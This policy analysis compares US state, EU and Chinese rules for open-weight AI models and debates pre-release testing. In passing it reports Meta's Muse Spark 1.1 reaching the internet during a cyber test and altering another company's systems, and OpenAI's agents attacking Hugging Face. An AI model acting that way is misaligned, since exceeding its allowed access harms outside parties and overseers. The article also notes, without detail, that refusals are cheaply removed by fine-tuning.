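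Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliated companies. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far third-party evaluators were involved. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

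SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for other people to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same reports as launching a closed service. A large developer has to disclose its assessment before or when it publishes the weights, which is the right time for a release it cannot reverse. But the law requires neither a worst-case fine-tuning test nor state approval of the release. A developer could comply by publishing an assessment done with all the model's safeguards in place, if this was consistent with its own framework.

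The law is also stricter about marginal risk than OpenAI was when it compared gpt-oss with rival models. A developer assessing catastrophic risk may disregard information that is already public in a similar form only if the source is something other than an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore can't dismiss dangerous instructions from its model merely because DeepSeek's model would provide them too, which avoids part of the problem of a rising baseline.

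Modified copies of open-weight models mostly fall outside SB 53. The law counts both original training and later fine-tuning toward a model's computing power, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. Someone who spends $50 removing the refusals from a frontier model therefore does not take on the duties of the company that trained it. That company must report again if it releases a substantially modified version itself, but not when someone else releases one.

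SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over some copies that others had fine-tuned. This requirement would have given developers a strong reason to make their safeguards tamper-resistant, but it could also have discouraged them from publishing large models, since no available safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning.

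SB 53's incident-reporting rules also fit open-weight models poorly. One category covers deaths or injuries that result from unauthorised access to a model's weights or unauthorised changes to them. If a licence lets everyone modify the weights, a harmful modification may count as authorised. Other categories, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, could still apply, but the developer could report an incident only if it learned that someone had used its model.

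### Do open-weight models reach the threshold?

The threshold may matter more than the wording about deployment. Training is commonly estimated to take about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so its initial training would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion.

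Kimi K3.1 Pro could still be over the threshold because later training also counts, and Moonshot greatly increased the computing power for that stage. Outsiders can't determine this without Moonshot's records. But the estimate suggests that a model can rank first among open-weight models and still fall outside a law written for frontier models. Models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token need less computing power to train, so a threshold based on computing power can miss some very capable ones.

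### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

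New York's law also counts publishing weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. Like California's law, it focuses on the company that trained the frontier model, so someone who cheaply modifies a downloaded copy is unlikely to have any duties. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped a dangerous open-weight release, whereas the amended law relies mainly on disclosure.

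Illinois' SB 315 also requires safety audits, a requirement that Crowell & Moring identify as setting Illinois apart from the other states. Audits could address a weakness of the disclosure laws, which leave outsiders to judge a company's account of its own testing. For example, an auditor with access to the records could examine the biology thresholds that OpenAI did not share with the reviewers of gpt-oss. An audit of an open-weight model would have to happen before the weights are published to affect that release. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors.

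### Three developers compared

The table applies these rules to Meta, Moonshot and an imaginary American start-up with a few million dollars in revenue. The start-up downloads a large open-weight model, fine-tunes it cheaply and publishes the result.

| Rule | Meta | Small US start-up | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Not named in the May agreements; CAISI can test its published weights | No duty; CAISI can test its published weights | No duty; CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 anyway |
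| Federal review before release | Can submit closed frontier models; the August text reportedly excluded open ones | Probably outside, because its model is open and less advanced | Outside in practice, because the review relies on voluntary cooperation |
| White House Accord | Signed; should hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Has not signed | Has not signed |
| California's SB 53 | Very likely a large developer; must publish its framework and report on each new frontier model, open or closed | No duties, because it did not use 10²⁶ operations itself | Depends on computing power; Kimi K3.1 Pro may fall below the threshold |
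| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Very likely covered as a large developer | Very unlikely to be covered | Depends on computing power, as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The likeliest of the three to need a safety audit | Unlikely to need one | Uncertain, and an audit would need Moonshot's cooperation |

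## What do the European Union and China ask of open-weight developers?

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed, binding rules for developers who publish weights. It spares open-source developers some paperwork, but the exemption ends once a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model and reduce its risks, just as for a comparable closed model. The European Commission has had the power to fine model developers since August 2026, but it has announced no action over an open-weight model. China mainly regulates the AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on the weights of its largest models, with lighter treatment for developers who publish them.

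### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It applies to developers outside Europe if they put such a model on the EU market. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market. A Chinese company can therefore take on duties in Europe by publishing weights on Hugging Face.

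The table shows which duties a developer escapes by releasing a model under a free and open-source licence.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
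| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks | Not required | Required |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks | Not required | Required |

The summary of training content could give outsiders information that the weights do not. In its template, the Commission asks developers to list their main data collections and explain their other sources, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Even a short summary would be an improvement for a model such as Kimi K3, whose training datasets NVIDIA lists as undisclosed, but it would not let a tester check whether a particular benchmark question was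 in the training data.

Exempting open-source developers from giving information to other companies is reasonable, since those companies can examine the model themselves. Exempting them from giving information to regulators is harder to justify. Regulators can also download the weights, but the weights do not show how the developer trained the model or what its internal tests found.

### Which licences qualify

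To qualify, a licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, impose special terms above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial agreement. The developer cannot charge for access to the model, though it can sell optional services around it. Licences may require users to credit the developer and may include narrow restrictions on dangerous uses.

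OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's recent models should pass this test because their licences allow nearly any use. Kimi K3 probably fails because larger companies that sell it as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3 is less clear because its licence requires large companies to pass a security review, which serves a safety purpose but depends on the size of the company. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could decide any of these cases differently.

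### When the exemption ends

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

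Early notice is especially useful for open weights because they cannot be recalled. The Act's preamble likewise states that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, an open licence does not automatically exempt a developer from the extra duties.

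Several influential open-weight models probably fell below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The computing time for gpt-oss-120b suggests a similar figure. Both estimates could be too low, because the guidelines also count computing power used to generate training data. If they are right, the Act would not have required OpenAI to run its worst-case test of gpt-oss unless the Commission had designated the model.

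The newest models are more likely to be covered. Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Moonshot used to train the much smaller Kimi K2. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the most heavily trained Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Such models would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but fall well short of the American threshold.

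The release date also affects when the rules apply. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 therefore have two extra years, but gpt-oss does not because it was released on 5 August 2025.

### People who modify a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, most people who change an open-weight model and publish the result do not need the same paperwork as the original developer. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider under the Act only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they cannot find out how much the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

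This threshold protects small companies and researchers, who would otherwise have to document every fine-tuned version. But because it is based on computing power rather than on what a change does, it can miss dangerous changes. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original computing power, so someone can publish a systemic-risk model without its refusals and take on none of the Act's duties for model providers.

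The rule could apply to a serious product such as Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten would become a provider if it offered the model in Europe and its own training had taken more than about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 770,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. To apply the rule, a regulator would also have to know which model Rakuten had started from.

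### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

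Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each new model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the external evaluation if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill that gap.

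After release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights counts under the Code as one way to provide access, so an open-weight developer can meet part of this commitment through the release itself.

A developer can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either predate the safety chapter or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must not create a materially new danger, and nothing known about its design, abilities or safeguards should make it riskier.

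OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show why this exception may be hard to use for open-weight models. The altered model scored below o3, a closed model that was on the market before the Code existed, on nearly every test. But under the Code, risk also depends on how a developer releases a model and how easily people can remove its safeguards, so lower scores alone would probably not make gpt-oss "similarly safe".

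The condition on reference models also limits the problem of a rising baseline. A developer cannot cite just any recent model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, because that model may never have had a full assessment. But the exception still relies heavily on the developer's own judgement of what would make a model riskier.

Signatories must also make their safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. No defence built into published weights has reliably met that standard. To comply honestly, an open-weight developer might instead have to show that its model lacks dangerous abilities even after hostile training. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open weights after release, and that it puts more emphasis on documentation, warnings to users and safeguards before release.

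### Who signed the Code

Mistral, Europe's best-known open-weight developer, signed the whole Code. So did several companies that publish the weights of some models and keep others closed, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and IBM. Companies that publish weights can therefore accept the Code, though OpenAI, Google and Amazon keep their most capable models closed.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He did not claim that it was incompatible with open weights. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, declining the chapters that have less to do with dangerous abilities. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions overreached.

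No Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. This may suit a company with a well-documented process of its own, but it could be difficult for one whose technical reports barely mention safety testing, as Casper and colleagues found for several Chinese models in 2025.

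### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, access their models for evaluation and require them to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered the safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate a model itself.

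Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put that group at about 20 in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. She said about 10 other companies had been asked about safety. The Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations, she said, because advanced models had become harder to assess.

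Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests, but it does not name them. Since most leading Chinese developers publish weights, some of these companies probably do too. It is unclear whether the requests to them concerned safety or copyright. OpenAI also publishes some weights, but public discussion of the request it received centred on attacks by its agents, not on gpt-oss.

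A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. The Commission is not publicly known to have ordered changes to an open-weight model or fined its developer, in Europe or elsewhere. The first request to a named open-weight developer would be informative, particularly if the Commission asked how the company monitors copies it does not run.

The Commission may also learn about problems from a developer's staff and from other companies. Its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Current or former staff could report undisclosed tests or training data that no one could find by studying the weights.

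### China's rules for public AI services

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file it with the cyberspace regulator. Most duties under Chinese AI rules fall on service providers, not users, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services*.

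In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from threats to the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

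The 2024 document warned that people might use AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but its tests focused mainly on content. Those tests show little about what someone could do with downloaded weights after removing the model's refusals.

The Interim Measures do not mention publishing weights, and they exclude organisations that develop AI without offering a service to the public in China. On a natural reading, uploading weights to a foreign site does not by itself require a security assessment or filing. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to both open and closed models, which is correct when a company uses either kind to offer a service to the public.

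Whether China's rules cover publishing weights alone makes little practical difference to DeepSeek or Moonshot, because both run services in China and have to meet the requirements for those. It matters more for a research group that only publishes weights. If another company downloads the group's model and turns it into a public chatbot in China, that company would be the provider and have its own duties.

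### Guidance, promises and testers

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to products built on it and that criminals can adapt such models. The framework is advisory and does not require companies to pass a test before publishing weights.

China may introduce more specific rules. Homeland Security Newswire reports that in July 2026 China's planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and a standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November the ministry said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers.

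In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They pledged to test their models with simulated attacks and to be more open about safety measures. Zhipu had already signed the international commitments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. An open-weight developer has to make that decision before publishing the model's weights.

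China has no single public testing institute comparable to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings together several universities and research bodies. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for frontier risks and has tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities. The laboratory also publishes its own models, so it is not a fully independent judge of open release. None of these groups is known to have the legal power to stop a company from publishing weights.

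### Should China limit open release?

In May 2026 an expert panel proposed three tiers for open release, in a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only registration, advanced technology would need a security review, and developers would keep the most sensitive frontier models private or limit them to use within China. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, drawing on Reuters, also describes talks between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, both open and closed.

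The panel's plan was advice, and the account of the talks came from three unnamed people. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that the government already had the power to limit open releases. That it had not done so suggested that officials did not yet consider the security risk serious enough to act. The newsletter advised watching for companies that stopped publishing their best models, or for signs of government-required limits.

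On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). In the same speech, he also warned about AI's advance. The official text contains no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. Homeland Security Newswire describes Xi's support for open source as unconditional, while The Wire China argues that limits may now be necessary.

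### The October proposal

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. For large models, the restricted technology would include weights, important checkpoints and source code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or had abilities at a world-leading level.

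According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the computing-power threshold by 20 October, and only four released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. The parameter test can therefore cover large models that fall below the computing-power threshold. "World-leading" could cover far more models, because the draft defines it as ranking in the global top ten on any of several measures, including usage.

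The official explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), treats the same restricted model differently depending on how foreigners get it.

| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence, with almost immediate approval |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence required |
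| Running it on the developer's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Offering access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |

This is a little odd as a safety measure, because publishing weights gives foreigners more control over a model than any other route, yet would get easier approval than a private installation. It makes more sense if the ministry also wants to spread Chinese technology and protect commercial secrets. The ministry says the AI controls are meant to keep the technology safe and controllable and to encourage open source. An automatic licence issued almost at once would leave no time for a serious evaluation of the model.

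The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of AI technology that can generate and disguise malicious code and attack critical infrastructure, if the technology meets specified thresholds. Technology that helps find software flaws would need a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Automatic licences would presumably not help a developer whose model fell under the ban. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model with strong hacking skills or only tools built for hacking.

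The ministry calls the proposed revision routine and says that it targets no country, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors calls it "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the supply of open models alone for now while making clear that it could cut it off. The proposed terms support that reading, because officials could later replace an automatic licence with a real review.

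### What has changed since October

One part of the package, a registration requirement for exports of the listed technologies, took effect immediately. Companies must register new exports before making them and must also register exports already under way. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, licensing weights for use abroad requires registration. The lighter treatment for open source is only in the draft, so companies cannot yet treat it as an exemption.

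Official sources have not fully explained how registration applies to weights that anyone can download without signing a contract. ChinaTalk noticed that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests that leading companies treat open release as subject to registration, and that registering has not prevented them from releasing their models.

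Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so those weights should stay outside the controls if the final version keeps that wording. ChinaTalk points out that this exclusion gives other developers a reason to publish large models before the list becomes final.

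Some companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. They connect these decisions with the proposed ban, but the timing does not prove that the ban caused them. Alibaba had kept a top model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot had probably chosen the training data for K3.1 Pro before the draft appeared, since it opened the model to users only a week afterwards. Companies may also have been responding to the earlier talks with officials, or to real attacks. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

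Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin reported that the list of controlled technologies and the scope of the registration requirement were still unsettled.

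## Should open-weight developers face the same evaluations as closed ones?

Some people want the same evaluations for every developer of capable models, some want lighter ones for those who publish weights, and some want stricter ones for them. Most defenders of open weights object to bans, delays and legal liability, but several accept tests before release. The three groups disagree less about testing than about what a developer should do when a test finds a dangerous ability or gives no clear answer, because a developer can't take back weights it has published.

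### The case for the same tests

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the fullest argument for equal treatment. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was responding to the August framework, which reportedly exempted open models. He thinks banning open-weight models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he argues that a developer should reduce a model's foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whatever it later does with the weights. In his view, the danger comes from what the model can do, and publishing the weights is a separate business decision.

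MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, the model reached the internet because the testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured its system. The model then altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, about four weeks after it started selling access to the model. By then it was already planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy finds it absurd that this plan should excuse the newer model from the tests that applied to the older one.

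The example is a good one because the model misbehaved while a tester was running it, so the danger did not depend on who held the weights. The phrase "business decision" is less convincing, because publishing the weights ends the developer's ability to monitor, patch or withdraw the model, which affects safety as well as revenue. This loss of control is a poor reason for an exemption, but it suggests that identical tests may not be enough for an open-weight model.

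Unequal treatment also produces odd results between companies. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025, Anthropic's closed Opus 4 and DeepSeek's updated R1. Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published R1 with few restrictions, although it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks did not measure the same things as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Nobody could tell without comparable tests of both models.

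### Why test if anyone can remove the safeguards?

People often object that testing an open-weight model is pointless because misusers will alter it first. MacCarthy illustrates the problem with an experiment by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit. Yoon took a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed, asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it through the developer's service or by distillation (training another model on its outputs). This only partly answers the objection, because a closed model's developer can still shut down an abusive account, and a distilled copy may be less capable than the original.

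The objection applies to tests of safeguards, not to tests of capability. A safeguard test measures how reliably a model refuses, so its result stops applying once someone removes the refusals. A capability test measures the most a model can do. Yoon's experiment showed that the refusals were gone, but not whether the instructions would have worked in a laboratory. Finding that out takes a capability test, whose result still applies after the safeguards are removed.

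Safeguard tests are still worth running because many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to alter it, and most companies leave its refusals in place. But a worrying capability result should count more against an open-weight model, because its developer cannot offset the risk with filters and account checks. It may be reasonable to sell access to a closed model but not to publish the weights of an open one with the same score.

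MacCarthy adds that a review has little force unless the government can ban a model that fails it. Testing is worthwhile even if no one could enforce such a ban, because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can still fix the model or keep it closed.

### The industry letter and the case for lighter rules

On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. According to MacCarthy, Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies were campaigning at the time against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

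The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibiting open weights or imposing "premature restrictions". They favour rigorous evaluation and simulated attacks, and do not ask for an exemption from testing. They also want the government to invest in shared evaluation tools. However, they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which might rule out holding back a model because of a test result alone.

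One of their main arguments is that open-weight models increase competition, because any cloud company can offer them and customers can shop around. In September, Mozilla, which signed the letter, said the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

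Those savings are a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against a test, since Revolut would have saved nearly as much by switching a month later. A review with no deadline would be more damaging, because a start-up could run out of money while waiting.

Some critics also suspect the motives of closed developers that warn about risk. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of these views are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper models threaten their advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, although OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights. Many of the signatories have commercial interests too, because they sell chips, cloud services or products that open models make more useful.

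The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation made a similar point to Cybernews after Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The comparison works for flaws that harm the model's user, such as being easy to hijack, but not when the flaw is that the model will help with an attack, because the attacker has no reason to switch to a fixed version.

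The defensive argument is stronger, and a real case supports it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed models to analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts. This is a good reason to want capable open-weight models available, including ones with hacking knowledge. It does not show that developers should skip the tests, since Z.ai could have tested GLM-5.2 thoroughly and still published it in time.

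### Zuckerberg's argument about power

Mark Zuckerberg argues for open release in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. He claims that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do today. Similarly, he argues that one person with an unmatched hacking system could break into almost anything, while widespread access would lead people to find and fix the flaws. He sees the greatest danger in leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

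This is a serious argument against leaving advanced AI to a few companies, and it does not depend on Meta's motives. But attackers and defenders with the same tools are not always evenly matched. An attacker needs only one unpatched system, while defenders have to protect all of them, and a small clinic may have the same model as the attacker but no staff with time to use it. Defense is even harder in biology, because knowing how to make a pathogen does not protect anyone from it.

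Zuckerberg treats biology separately. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he would focus on controlling physical materials and speeding up new treatments. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". That approach suits a closed model much better than an open one, because Meta could not take back weights it had released.

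He proposes more demanding oversight than readers of his argument might expect. He wants frontier developers to give the government mid-training checkpoints, so that officials can examine a model and repair critical systems before its release. He also says Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He doesn't distinguish between open and closed models in either proposal.

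Early access would give the government more time to test a model than it would have if it reviewed only the finished version. But post-training can change a model a great deal, so officials would also need to test the final version. Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review period and warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He accepts that more time may be worthwhile when American companies have a longer lead. His plan does not specify who could delay the release if officials found a serious problem in the last checkpoint.

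Zuckerberg's emphasis has also shifted. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he had cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year later, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the renewed commitment to open models might help Meta regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of its rivals'. The two positions are compatible, since the 2026 essay promises only "some" open models.

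Not all of Zuckerberg's critics oppose open weights. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to pause advanced AI and doubts anyone could control it. They also quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees that open-source AI is important but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed. Lane's point is a reason to help smaller developers, so the cost of testing matters more.

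### The cost to small and domestic developers

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, explains how rules can burden open developers more than closed ones. It warns of a "regulatory cliff", where a developer suddenly faces heavy and uncertain duties once its model passes a threshold. Closed developers can meet such duties more easily because they control who uses their models. If a court can hold a developer liable for what strangers do with a modified copy, a careful open-weight developer may have no sure way to comply.

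This is a good argument against broad liability, but the author does not extend it to testing. The author would accept requiring frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and record their reasons for the release, and sees few compelling objections to this much transparency. Although the author is one of the more forceful critics of precaution, this position on testing before release is fairly close to MacCarthy's.

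Cost remains a problem even when the duties are clear. A $1 million evaluation would add 0.2% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but 20% to the cost of a $5 million one. Starting with cheap tests would spare most small developers this expense, but a company whose model tested near a danger level would still need help paying for further evaluation.

Later evidence supports the article's assessment of the danger less well. In August 2025 its author wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". Since then, UK AISI has measured a large increase in models' hacking ability, and CrowdStrike has reported real attacks by hackers using DeepSeek's model. There is still much less public evidence of real harm in biology.

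Another objection is that American rules would bind only American companies. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. If testing drove American developers out of the market, customers might move to models that had faced less scrutiny. Hedlin (2026) shares this worry in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but he wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models rather than exempt them from safety standards.

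MacCarthy would require every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the tests to gain access to the American market. That would remove American developers' disadvantage at home, and he thinks it would give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing. The requirement would not help American developers compete in countries without it.

### The case for stricter tests

Because nobody can undo the release of weights, some researchers want more evidence beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as an open question whether some open-weight models should face special requirements.

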